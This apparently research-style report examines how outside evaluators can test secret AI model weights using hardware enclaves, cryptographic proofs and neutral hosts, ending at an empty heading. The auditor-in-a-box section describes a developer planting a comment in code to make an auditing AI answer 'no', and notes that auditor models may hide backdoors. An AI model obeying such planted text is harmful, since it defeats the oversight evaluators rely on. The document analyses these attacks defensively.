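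### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The earlier tests used Hopper chips and fairly small models. Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich found losses of 4–8% on the H100, which shrank as prompts and batches grew. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, reported less than 1% extra delay with a larger model and long prompts. Schambach and colleagues found far higher overhead on an H200. The 2026 tests include much larger models. McCann-Sayles and Verma report Pour Demain's results for GLM-5.1, and NVIDIA tested a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its B300 chips.

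| Source | Model (weights) | Hardware | Workload | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | Llama 2 (7 billion) | H100 | Various prompt and batch sizes | 4–8% less throughput |
| Hazy Research | Qwen (32 billion) | H100 | Prompts of about 8,000 tokens | Under 1% more delay |
| Schambach and colleagues | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | One H200 | 128-token prompts and answers | 35–63% on throughput |
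| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1 (744 billion) | Eight H200s | Ordinary running | 6.7% more time |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | GLM-5.1 (744 billion) | Eight H200s | With interpretability hooks | 33.4% more time |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3 (8 billion) | One B200 | Unpatched software | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion) | Eight B200s | 1,024-token prompts, 2,048-token answers | About 3% less throughput |
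| NVIDIA | Qwen3.5 (397 billion) | B300 server | 1,024- or 8,192-token prompts, 1,024-token answers | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |

Some of these percentages measure added running time and others measure lost throughput, so they cannot be compared directly. A job that takes 33.4% more time has 25% lower throughput, and a 39% loss of throughput makes a job take 64% longer.

Schambach and colleagues probably measured such a high overhead because they used a small model and short texts. Each step was brief, so fixed delays took up much of its time. The overhead fell from 63% to 35% as they increased the batch from one request to 64. Their serving software also dated from early 2025 and probably lacked the newer patches.

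In NVIDIA's own results, the performance loss was 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings, although the company advertises 98% of normal performance. NVIDIA sells the chips, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so all three may have an interest in reporting small losses. Still, the ETH Zurich result suggests that a loss of a few percent is realistic for ordinary use, at least with well-configured software.

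Enclaves on ordinary processors add a similar percentage overhead, but the processors themselves are far too slow for frontier-scale models. When Chrapek and colleagues ran a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model on two Intel server processors, each token took more than 200 milliseconds, roughly the time a person needs to read a word.

### Why research tools suffer more

Pour Demain's tests used vLLM-Lens, the tool for capturing and steering activations. It attaches hooks to the model, small pieces of Python code that copy out the activations as each layer runs. The GPU runs no Python when it replays a recording, so vLLM-Lens has to switch the recording off. The CPU then sends every instruction separately, and each one incurs the enclave's delay.

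McCann-Sayles and Verma separate the two effects with a second set of timings, apparently from a different model that they do not name.

| Configuration | Without enclave | With enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Recording off, no hooks | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Recording off, hooks attached | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

Switching off the recording raises the enclave's overhead from 11.1% to 33.1%, and the hooks add only about five percentage points more. The 33.1% and GLM-5.1's 33.4% seem to come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure the hooks' overhead.

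Using hooks inside an enclave takes 4.9 times as long as normal use, and about two thirds of the extra time comes from switching off the recording rather than from the enclave. Switching it off makes the model 3.6 times slower even on an ordinary server. The tool's announcement reported a slowdown of only about 20%, perhaps because its baseline already ran without recordings.

Engineers could probably recover much of this time. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest switching off the recording only for the layers that a researcher wants to read, but leave this for future work. A developer could also include the copying in the recording as another GPU operation. The developer and researcher would have to choose the layers in advance, which would suit a fixed set of experiments better than open-ended exploration.

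These timings come from Tinfoil, which sells the platform. Alejandro Tlaie, who conducted the research at Pour Demain, has since moved to OpenMined, and the two organisations planned an event on it in Brussels in November. The announcement, OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), reports that a 744-billion-weight model takes 5–7% longer to run inside an enclave, which agrees with Tinfoil's figure for ordinary running. It does not mention the much larger slowdown with hooks, which matters more to anyone planning white-box research.

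### Models too large for one server

A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need

1,000 / 80 = 12.5,

or 13 GPUs, and a standard server holds eight. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes between them, which is just enough. Eight B200s have 1,464 usable gigabytes, which leaves more room for the cache, the model's working memory of the conversations in progress. When the cloud company Vultr loaded GLM-5, another 744-billion-weight model, onto eight B200s, the model took up about 89 gibibytes (slightly larger units than gigabytes) on each GPU. Another 64 were left for the cache, enough for about 690,000 tokens.

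NVIDIA's software did not support enclaves of this size at first. The H100 first supported confidential computing in 2023, but running a whole eight-GPU Hopper server as one enclave requires a later feature called Protected PCIe, generally available since CUDA 12.8. For Blackwell, NVIDIA's notes for driver release 580 list only single-GPU enclaves. Asad and Grunseid used release 595 to run an enclave with eight GPUs.

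The largest models need more than one B200 server, and companies also spread smaller models across several servers to make them faster. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes serving GLM-5.2 on 24 B300s in three servers, where some groups of GPUs process prompts and must then pass their cache to another group that generates the answers.

Normally, a GPU can send such data straight to the network. Confidential mode blocks this, so the data must pass through the CPU on each server and over slow encrypted connections on both sides. Asad and Grunseid explain why this would make it harder to separate reading from writing, but they did not measure the effect. There seem to be no published measurements for any large model in an enclave that spans several servers.

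A rough calculation suggests that the delay from sending encrypted data between servers depends heavily on how the developer divides the model. Suppose one server holds the first 40 layers and another holds the other 40. For each token, the first server sends 8,192 activations of two bytes each, or 16 kilobytes. With 32 answers in progress, it sends about half a megabyte per step, which takes 0.05 milliseconds at 10 gigabytes per second, or 0.1 milliseconds for both encrypted connections. In Asad and Grunseid's tests of larger models, a step took roughly 10 to 20 milliseconds, so this would add about 1%, not counting the network itself. If each server instead held half of every layer, they would need at least 80 exchanges per step, and the delay would be about 8 milliseconds. An evaluator who does not need fast replies could therefore use the simpler division by layers.

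Each additional server also adds reports to verify. Two servers with eight GPUs each produce two CPU reports and 16 GPU reports. Before opening an encrypted connection, each enclave has to check the other's report, because the host could otherwise insert a machine of its own. If both servers receive the same decryption key, an attacker who breaks into either one can decrypt the whole model. The developer could reduce this risk by encrypting each server's share of the weights with a separate key.

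The host can see the timing and size of messages between the servers even when they are encrypted. If one server sends a message for every new token, the host can count the messages to learn each answer's length, without the delicate timing attack that Song and colleagues needed. If the experts are on different servers, the traffic may also hint at which ones a prompt activates. The enclaves could hide these patterns by sending messages of a fixed size at fixed times, though this would waste some capacity.

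The 72-GPU enclaves of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin generation avoid some of these problems. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises performance comparable to that of unencrypted models and describes a version for companies that build frontier models. VentureBeat mentions AMD's Helios as an alternative based on open standards. Independent tests like Asad and Grunseid's would show whether NVIDIA's promise holds for a full rack.

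### What the benchmarks leave out

In confidential mode, NVIDIA turns off the tools that engineers use to find slow or faulty operations, because detailed timings could leak secrets. One common method of timing GPU operations can return negative values. The H100 has a mode that restores the tools but disables the protections, so engineers can safely use it only with public or invented data. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier jobs could leave a GPU in a bad state. One test showed a performance loss of 16% when the real figure was 2%, and they had to restart the machine before each run to get reliable results. In an evaluation, every restart would require new attestation.

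Operators may be tempted to leave a remote login in the enclave for emergencies. *Is private inference real yet?* (amiller, May 2026) reported that every model the company Phala ran on the RedPill service used a development image that let the operator log in. The attestation report was still accurate, because the login was part of the measured software.

**Updates.** Both sides have to approve every change to the driver or the serving program. This includes the patches that reduce the overhead to a few percent, which the standard serving programs do not yet contain. The two sides can review the patched software or accept the 30–40% loss. The slower version may be better for a short evaluation, because a two-day review would take as much time as the enclave adds to six days of computing with hooks. Security fixes cannot be put off, so the parties should agree beforehand on who will review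 them and how quickly.

All the benchmarks in the table used models with public weights and publicly available serving software, so a developer's proprietary serving software may perform differently. If it relies on copying tokens while the GPU works, as SGLang does, it could lose a third of its throughput until engineers adapt it. The developer could switch to open software, but Google found this too much work for the Gemini pilot.

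Some companies already rent out large models in enclaves. Phala, for example, offers GLM-5.2 and has tested it on eight H200s. These services do not help much with a closed model unless its developer trusts the company with the encrypted weights. The Gemini pilot needed only one H100, but a trillion-weight model would take up a whole server of newer chips for the length of the evaluation. The developer could otherwise use that server for customers or its own research.

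**Other chips.** *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, reported after an industry workshop in October 2025 that Google's own AI chips (TPUs) did not yet support confidential computing. Developers increasingly use several kinds of chip. A developer whose model runs on chips without enclave features would have to adapt the model to NVIDIA chips, as Google did for the pilot, or use the weaker bridge design, which does not encrypt data between the CPU and the AI chip. Adapting a model can slightly change how it rounds numbers, so the evaluator should check that the adapted model gives much the same answers as the public version.

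GPUs exchange much more data during training than while answering questions. Asad and Grunseid measured a training slowdown of 10–13% for two models of just over 40 billion weights on eight B200s. For one of the models, the slowdown was 24% when it used one-byte numbers. They attribute the entire slowdown to the encrypted connections between GPUs, so better serving software would not help.

### Which research is practical now

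Evaluators can already run ordinary question-and-answer tests in an enclave if the model fits on one server. A server with B200s can hold a model with a trillion one-byte weights. The enclave would typically add a few percent to the computing time, or perhaps 15% if the answers are short.

The GLM-5.1 test showed that capturing and steering activations is also practical on one server. An experiment that takes 30 hours on an ordinary machine with the same tools would take about 40 in an enclave. The delay is inconvenient but would rarely prevent an evaluator from doing the work.

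Training a small LoRA add-on inside an enclave should be feasible for models that leave enough spare memory, although the published tests have not covered it. Retraining all the weights of a trillion-weight model is not practical yet. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every weight, so a model of that size needs 16 terabytes, the memory of eleven servers with eight B200s each. To check whether a very large model has a hidden skill, an evaluator will therefore have to rely on an add-on or ask the developer to do the full retraining on its own machines.

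## Cryptographic methods that need no trusted hardware

A developer who puts weights in an enclave has to trust the chip makers and whoever guards the machine. Homomorphic encryption, multi-party computation and zero-knowledge proofs do not require this trust and run on ordinary computers, but they need far more computation or communication than an enclave does.

### A weighted sum with two secrets

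Suppose a model has two secret weights, 3 and 5, and an evaluator has a secret test input, 2 and 4. The model computes

3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26.

A language model consists mostly of sums like this one, with other functions in between.

Homomorphic encryption lets the developer compute on numbers it cannot read. In a toy version, the evaluator picks a secret key, 1,009, and hides each number by adding a random multiple of the key. The 2 becomes 2 + 7 × 1,009 = 7,065, and the 4 becomes 4 + 3 × 1,009 = 3,031. The developer applies its weights to these:

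3 × 7,065 + 5 × 3,031 = 36,350.

The evaluator divides by 1,009 and keeps the remainder, which is 26. The developer has seen neither the input nor the answer. This version is easy to break, so real schemes add small random errors. These errors grow with each operation until a slow procedure called bootstrapping reduces them.

The encryption protects the input, but the reply can reveal the weights. Dividing 36,350 by 1,009 also gives a quotient of 36, which is 7 times the first weight plus 3 times the second. The evaluator chose the 7 and the 3, and can combine this equation with the answer, 26, to work out both weights. The developer therefore has to randomise its reply as well. The evaluator still has no evidence that the developer used its real weights.

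In multi-party computation, several computers calculate a result together, and *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) defines the goal as nobody learning more about the others' inputs than the output reveals. Here the developer and the evaluator run one computer each. They split every secret into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and each computer holds one. Each can add its shares by itself, but multiplying a secret weight *w* by a secret input *x* takes some preparation. The two sides need random numbers *a*, *b* and *c* = *ab*, also split into shares so that neither knows them. They then reveal *w* − *a* and *x* − *b* to each other, which gives away nothing about *w* or *x*, and use the identity

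*wx* = *c* + (*w* − *a*)*b* + (*x* − *b*)*a* + (*w* − *a*)(*x* − *b*).

If *w* is 3, *x* is 2, *a* is 7 and *b* is 9, this gives 63 − 36 − 49 + 28 = 6. Each side can compute its own share of the 6 without seeing the other's.

This method requires much more computation and communication when the weights are secret. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a system whose weights are public, so each computer can multiply its shares by them without contacting the others. With secret weights, each of these multiplication layers would need random numbers prepared in advance and an exchange of messages. Most published systems also assume that all parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn from what they see. Detecting a party that cheats requires still more computation and communication, and the basic protocol does not check that the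 developer entered the right weights.

A zero-knowledge proof does address that problem. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash of 3, 5 and a random number that stops anyone from guessing them. The evaluator later sends the input openly. The developer returns 26 with a proof that it knows weights that match the commitment and produce this answer. To make the proof, the developer also commits to the intermediate numbers in the calculation. A random challenge, chosen only after that commitment, determines which combination of those numbers the developer must show to be consistent. A developer who had cheated anywhere in the calculation would be extremely unlikely to pass.

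| Method | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Hides the test from the developer | Shows which weights ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes, if the developer randomises its reply | Yes | No |
| Multi-party computation | Yes, if the parties follow the protocol | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes: those in the commitment |

None of these methods prevents a model's outputs from revealing its weights. If a model multiplies its two inputs by the weights 3 and 5 and adds the results, an evaluator can submit (1, 0) to get 3 and (0, 1) to get 5. The developer still needs to limit outputs, as it does with an enclave.

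### Costs for language models

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that use encryption, multi-party computation or both. The largest model any of them ran with full protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has since presented a faster homomorphic encryption system called THEMIS.

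Zero-knowledge proofs have improved much more. *DiFR* (2025) cited a system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a model with seven billion weights. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 400 billion weights. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a competing system from MoonMath.ai and compares it with FlashProve.

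| System | Model (weights) | Time | Data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, multi-party | 7–13 billion | 23–38 s per token | 12–19 GB per token, plus 255–419 GB of prepared keys per query | Das and colleagues |
| PUMA, multi-party | 7–13 billion | 164 s per token | 2.1 GB per token | Das and colleagues |
| BumbleBee, both methods | 7–13 billion | 832 s per token | 5.6 GB per token | Das and colleagues |
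| NEXUS, homomorphic | 7–13 billion | 52 s per token in batches of 32, about 28 minutes singly | Not given | Das and colleagues |
| THEMIS, homomorphic | 8 billion | About 366 s for a 128-token input | Not given | Fan and colleagues |
| Sable, proof | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB per proof | Solberg |
| FlashProve, zero-knowledge proof | 401 billion | About 9 s per 1,024-token window | 18.8 MB per proof | Solberg |

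The table cannot show which system is best. Das and colleagues found that only one of 1,891 pairs of systems had directly comparable published results. For example, SIGMA's times exclude key preparation, and NEXUS appears fast only when it processes 32 requests together.

Das and colleagues estimate that computing on protected data takes three to five orders of magnitude longer than ordinary computing. An enclave usually adds a few percent to the running time. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Proofs are nearly two orders of magnitude slower than enclaves, while the other two methods are three to five orders slower.

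With THEMIS, an evaluator could ask an eight-billion-weight model 500 multiple-choice questions of 128 tokens each in about 51 hours on one H100. That would fit into a three-week evaluation, and the developer would see neither the questions nor the answers. Longer answers from larger models are impractical. For a 70-billion-weight model, Das and colleagues project that SIGMA's method would take about 115 seconds and 58 gigabytes of communication per token. At that rate, a thousand answers of 500 tokens each would take almost two years and require exchanging 29 million gigabytes.

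The overhead comes mainly from functions such as softmax, which turns scores into proportions, rather than from weighted sums. These functions take many rounds of messages or long chains of encrypted operations. Many systems replace them with simpler approximations, so an evaluator using such a system tests a slightly different model.

### Commitments and spot checks

A developer can already commit to a model's weights with little computation. Before an evaluation, the developer can publish a hash of the weight file combined with a random number. If a regulator later asks whether the developer released the model that the evaluator tested, an inspector can hash the released file with the same random number and compare the two hashes. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a trillion one-byte weights takes about 17 minutes. The developer needs a separate commitment for every version it serves,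 because rounding the weights changes the hash.

An inspector needs access to the file to do this. A zero-knowledge proof allows the check from outside, but it requires a special commitment that takes longer to compute. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, so a trillion weights would take 34 to 39 hours. FlashProve seems much faster. The Chinese news site DoNews reports that committing to the 400-billion-weight model took about 39 minutes on one H100, and that an ordinary home processor can check a proof in 17 seconds (杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*).

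Proving every answer would be very expensive, but a developer could prove a random sample. At 95 times the normal cost, proving one answer in 10,000 adds about 1% to the computing bill. Suppose the developer secretly uses another model for a fraction *f* of its answers. If the evaluator picks *n* answers at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* at 1% and *n* at 300, that is 95%. The evaluator must choose after the developer has answered. This is feasible because a provider can construct the proof later from a saved conversation, as *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) explains.

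Current proof systems have limits that matter for such checks. By default, FlashProve proves only one token, the model's top choice after a window of text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. This mode does not check random sampling, and a reply that the developer has cut short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including sampling and where it ends, but each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would leak them all, and recommends Sable only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic and its academic partners have verified FlashProve's protocol with the proof checker Lean, but they have only tested the programs that implement it.

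Both systems also generate proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from run to run. Sable's version of one Qwen model disagrees with the original on the most likely next token in 13.7% of cases, and FlashProve's version of its model disagrees in 7–9%. An honest developer serving the ordinary version would therefore fail an exact check. Either the developer would have to serve the whole-number version to everyone, or the evaluator would have to accept a looser test.

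A valid proof also gives little information about what kind of model the developer committed to. Gong and colleagues show how a provider can advertise a large model but fill most of it with weights that do nothing, as if our developer had sold 3, 5, 0 and 0 as a four-weight model. The provider can then run the small model and still produce valid proofs for the large one. This would cheat a customer who pays for a large model, but it matters less to a safety evaluator, who wants to know how the committed model behaves, whatever its size.

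Some methods are faster because they prove only part of a computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to all the intermediate numbers, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the model. Checking them takes 12 milliseconds. The older zkLLM system took 388 seconds to make a full proof for the same seven-billion-weight model. But the newer method's 3.4-megabyte proof includes the weights along the path, so the developer of a closed model could not allow many checks. The checks might also miss a small change elsewhere in the model.

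*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate zero-knowledge proof for each part of a layer. Each proof is under four kilobytes regardless of the layer's width, so its size does not reveal the architecture. In principle, a developer could use this to prove that a probe's score came from a particular layer of the committed model. The tests covered only narrow layers, with widths up to 768.

### Combining proofs with enclaves

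A developer can combine enclaves, which are good at keeping secrets with little overhead, with proofs, which can show that a result is correct even if the hardware has failed. The survey *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) mentions a tool from Tinfoil, the enclave company, that ties a commitment to the weights to the enclave's measurement, so the attestation report identifies the model as well as the program.

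The enclave could run the whole evaluation, and the developer could add zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample of the answers. An attacker with stolen attestation keys, like those TEE.fail extracted, could forge the enclave's attestation report but not the proofs. The proofs would not stop that attacker from stealing the weights. FlashProve's security depends on a hash function instead of elliptic curves, so it should withstand quantum computers better than AMD's attestation signatures.

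Multi-party computation could make the weights harder to steal. If an Intel enclave held one share of each weight and an AMD enclave held the other, an attacker would have to break both. But the two machines would still exchange gigabytes for every token. A less demanding role for an enclave is to prepare the random numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, a job that many systems give to a trusted "dealer". The dealer never handles the weights, but if it revealed *a* to the evaluator, the evaluator could add it to *w* − *a* and get the weight.

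### An AI model as the trusted go-between

Multi-party computation can in principle evaluate any function, but someone has to specify the function exactly. Nobody can write a formula for whether a piece of training code teaches a model to recognise safety tests. The auditor-in-a-box proposal of 2026 would give such questions to an openly available language model, which would examine both sides' secrets inside a hardware enclave and release only a verdict. The method therefore still depends on trusted hardware.

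The two sides first sign a plan that lists the inputs, the instructions to the model, any ordinary code and the permitted output. Each then encrypts its material for the enclave. The developer might supply its training code, and the evaluator a confidential list of warning signs. Simple code at the output can restrict the verdict to yes or no, so even a malfunctioning model releases at most one bit per run. At one run a week, leaking a 256-bit key would take about five years.

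Both sides must trust the auditor model to answer correctly and to have no hidden bias towards either of them. Its weights are public, so they can test it beforehand, but they cannot rule out a backdoor by inspecting the weights. This would be a concern if, for instance, the developer under examination had trained the auditor. Attestation shows which model ran, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm this independently, but neither shows that the model's judgement was sound.

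A more serious objection is that the developer being examined can use its own documents to attack the auditing model. It could put a comment in the training code telling the model to answer "no", and practise on an identical copy until the trick worked. The proposal's suggested defence is to choose at random among several models and let each side add a secret filter against such instructions. This would make an attack harder, but a trick that fools one model often fools others, and the filters add code that could leak information.

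The designers also propose an appeals process. A developer who thinks the auditor has wrongly accused it can submit further evidence inside the enclave, and a public log records failed attempts so that nobody can secretly retry until one succeeds. This handles false alarms quite well, but it does not help when the auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model, because the developer has no reason to appeal and the evaluator cannot see the evidence.

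The auditor can also examine only what the two sides give it. A developer could submit clean code and train its models with different code. The designers propose that human auditors visit regularly to check that the enclave still receives the real data and to look for new questions, so the method would reduce but not eliminate the need for human access.

A working prototype exists, but its demonstration lets anyone log in as both parties, and no determined opponent has tested it. For now, the method seems better suited to sorting large numbers of test answers, where people can check a sample of the verdicts, than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

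## Who hosts and operates the enclave

Hardware enclaves are weak against physical attacks, so it matters who owns the machine and who guards the building. The test questions are at greater risk if the developer hosts the evaluation, and the weights are at greater risk if the evaluator hosts it.

A leak of the weights would usually do more harm than a leak of the test questions, because an evaluator can write new questions but a developer cannot recall a stolen model. This is probably why developers prefer to host evaluations themselves, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, but their machines may not be the best place for every test.

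### Four possible hosts

In the double-blind procedure of Trask and colleagues, the party that launches the enclave gains only the power to switch it off. This holds only if the cloud company is independent of both sides, because a party that owns the data center can physically access the machine.

| Host | Who can touch the machine | Whose secrets are at risk | Who can switch it off | Who would probably pay | Who would answer for a leak |
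|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own staff | Mainly the evaluator's | The developer | The developer | The developer, under its contract with the evaluator |
| Government institute or national laboratory | Government staff and contractors | The developer's, and those of any outside evaluator | The government | Taxpayers | The government, as far as the law allows anyone to sue it |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company's staff | Both sides' | The cloud company, and whoever rents the machine | Whoever rents the machine | The cloud company, probably up to a limit in the contract |
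| Neutral facility | The facility's staff | Both sides' | The facility | Users, donors or a levy on developers | The facility, if it has enough money or insurance |

Renting the machine is a small part of the cost. At an assumed $5 an hour per GPU, an eight-GPU server costs about $20,000 for three weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* loosely estimates that a basic outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more, and audits with continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. A government or neutral facility would also have to pay for guards, engineers and servers that stand idle between evaluations. Donors have paid for some of the work so far. OpenMined says a multi-year commitment from Coefficient Giving supported its software from the early prototypes to the Gemini pilot.

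No host could fully compensate a developer for a stolen frontier model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends contractual liability for breaches and professional sanctions for auditors who mishandle information. Those penalties should make people more careful, but a nonprofit evaluator could not pay for the loss of a model worth billions. If several hosts had held the weights, the developer might not be able to show which one leaked them. The developer could mark each copy by changing a few weights very slightly, but each copy would then have a different hash, and the evaluator would need to check that the changes did not affect the test.

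### Separating the host from the key

Someone other than the host can hold the key that decrypts the weights. In the earlier example, a cloud company owned the machine, but the developer's key service controlled the release of the key. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* offers developers three deployment layouts that distribute trust differently, so that as many developers as possible will agree to take part. The three arrangements below show how trust can shift, though they may not match the paper's layouts.

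- **The developer hosts the machine and keeps the key.** The evaluator has to trust the chip makers, and has to trust the developer not to tamper with the machine.
- **The evaluator hosts the machine, and the developer keeps the key.** The developer has to trust the chip makers, the evaluator's guards and everyone the guards let in.
- **A third party hosts the machine, and each side keeps the key to its own secrets.** Both have to trust the chip makers, and trust the third party not to tamper with the machine or let the other side do so.

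In all three cases, the developer can refuse to release the key. So even a government that buys its own servers needs the developer's consent to evaluate a closed model, unless it has the legal power to demand access.

The developer has less control once the evaluation starts, because the enclave already holds the key. The approved program could require the developer's permission every hour to continue, and erase the weights if none arrived. That would limit the damage if the host behaved suspiciously, but it would also let the developer stop a test that was going badly, so the contract should require the developer to explain any early stop.

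An enclave can make a neutral host easier to accept. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on private benchmarks, compares an ordinary trusted third party with a host that uses confidential computing. The ordinary third party must keep the weights private and prevent the test from contaminating the model. In an enclave, the hardware does part of this work, so the facility's administrators do not need read access to either side's files. They could still tamper with the machine, but a facility can more easily watch a few people with access to a locked cage than everyone with a password.

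### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

OpenAI has already placed the weights of a closed model in a government building. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. In August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3, after moving to a classified network earlier in the year. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine.

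Keating (2026) reported in the Vox article *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived in May 2025 with armed security and the weights in locked metal briefcases. Van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

The known protections were therefore the briefcases, the armed escort and the classified network. Venado's chips combine a CPU with a Hopper GPU, but the laboratory did not say in its announcement whether it uses hardware enclaves or whether its administrators can read the weights. OpenAI presumably relied on security clearances, guards and criminal penalties, much as the government does for its own secrets.

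OpenAI's deployment of o3 at Los Alamos is good evidence that a leading developer will let its weights leave its own data centres if it trusts the host, but weaker evidence that it would do so for outside evaluation. Los Alamos was a customer that wanted to use the model for research on subjects such as the aging of plutonium. A developer has less reason to make such arrangements for an evaluator who wants to find faults in its model. The laboratory's users also needed only answers from o3, not access to its activations or permission to retrain it.

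A developer that installed a closed model on an ordinary company's premises would take a greater risk, since few companies have a classified network or armed guards. Enclaves would be more useful there, because they would stop the customer's administrators from simply copying the weights file. But the customer would have the machine for months or years, which is enough time for a physical attack.

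### Clean rooms and clean teams

*Frontier AI Auditing* borrows two methods from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated physical or digital space for examining sensitive information. A clean team is a group of people who may see that information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

Suppose a company is thinking of buying a competitor and wants to know whether the competitor's customers are profitable. If its sales managers saw the competitor's price lists and the deal then fell through, they could use the prices to undercut the competitor. So the company sends a clean team of outside accountants, who study the lists in a clean room and report only the overall profits.

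An evaluation could work similarly. Three of the evaluator's staff might see the model's architecture on the developer's premises, while their colleagues received only the conclusions. The three would not work on projects for competing developers for an agreed period. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests having different auditors examine different parts of a company. If information is too sensitive for even a small team, an AI system could summarize it.

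The comparison with mergers is imperfect because both companies in a merger usually want the deal, which gives the seller a reason to put useful documents in the room, whereas a developer may be happy for an audit to find nothing. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do, and that an arbitrator settle disputes. It also calls for evaluation environments that stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, which rules out an ordinary guarded room on the company's premises. McCann-Sayles and Verma call their enclave design a "verifiable clean room".

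The developers' own position is more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessors complement a company's internal safety work but do not replace it. Assessors can confirm the company's results, test its claims with different methods, or supply expertise it lacks. The Forum says they should get "only the minimum information necessary", with protection for the weights and training data, and should prove they can handle sensitive access before they receive it.

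Requiring evaluators to prove their security first seems reasonable if they want to hold a copy of the weights, but less so if they will only receive three percentages from an enclave on the developer's premises. The minimum-information rule also depends on who decides what is necessary. A developer may think answers from an API are enough to test for deception, while the evaluator wants activations for the reasons in the first section. The Forum lists secure testing environments among the areas that need more work, but its report does not say who should run them.

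### What European law can require

The European Union has the strongest legal power to demand access, set out in Article 92 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 92*, text as of July 2026). The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider (the company that puts it on the market, usually the developer) is complying with the Act, if documents and other information have not settled the question. It may also investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The provider must comply or risk a fine.

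The Act itself does not mention weights here, but the European Commission's later *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists model weights among what an access decision may cover. It also lists the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use, up to and beyond the access that the provider's own employees have. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026.

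The Commission can therefore require access to weights when this is appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A developer might argue in court that the regulation goes further than the Act, though "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase. No public decision seems to have addressed this argument yet.

The Commission can have access to weights without holding a copy of them. It must specify the technical means and conditions of access in each decision, so it could choose an enclave on the developer's machines, or perhaps ask for one elsewhere. The mention of the provider's hosting infrastructure suggests that the drafters mainly expected the weights to stay there.

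Two parts of the regulation would affect the design of such an enclave. First, providers must ensure that technical constraints do not materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A fixed menu of experiments, or a very low cap on data leaving the enclave, might break this rule if the Commission wanted to do exploratory research. Second, the Commission may require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. The limited log suggested earlier for double-blind evaluations might satisfy both sides if someone other than the developer held it.

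When judging whether an expert is independent under the regulation, the Commission considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with the provider or its competitors during at least the previous 12 months. This could count against many of the most experienced evaluators, because developers hire them. Experts must declare their interests, keep business secrets confidential and maintain suitable security. The provider may object to an expert in writing, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also dismiss an expert whose security turns out to be inadequate.

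These powers belong to the Commission and the experts it appoints. A university researcher or a nonprofit acting on its own cannot use them.

The EU's code of practice is weaker because developers choose whether to sign it, and its call for "appropriate" access is too vague for an evaluator to insist on weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest making deeper access safe through accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what each person needs, a ban on wireless connections from outside devices, and escorts for visitors. A developer could adopt all of these without an enclave.

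### Voluntary review in the United States

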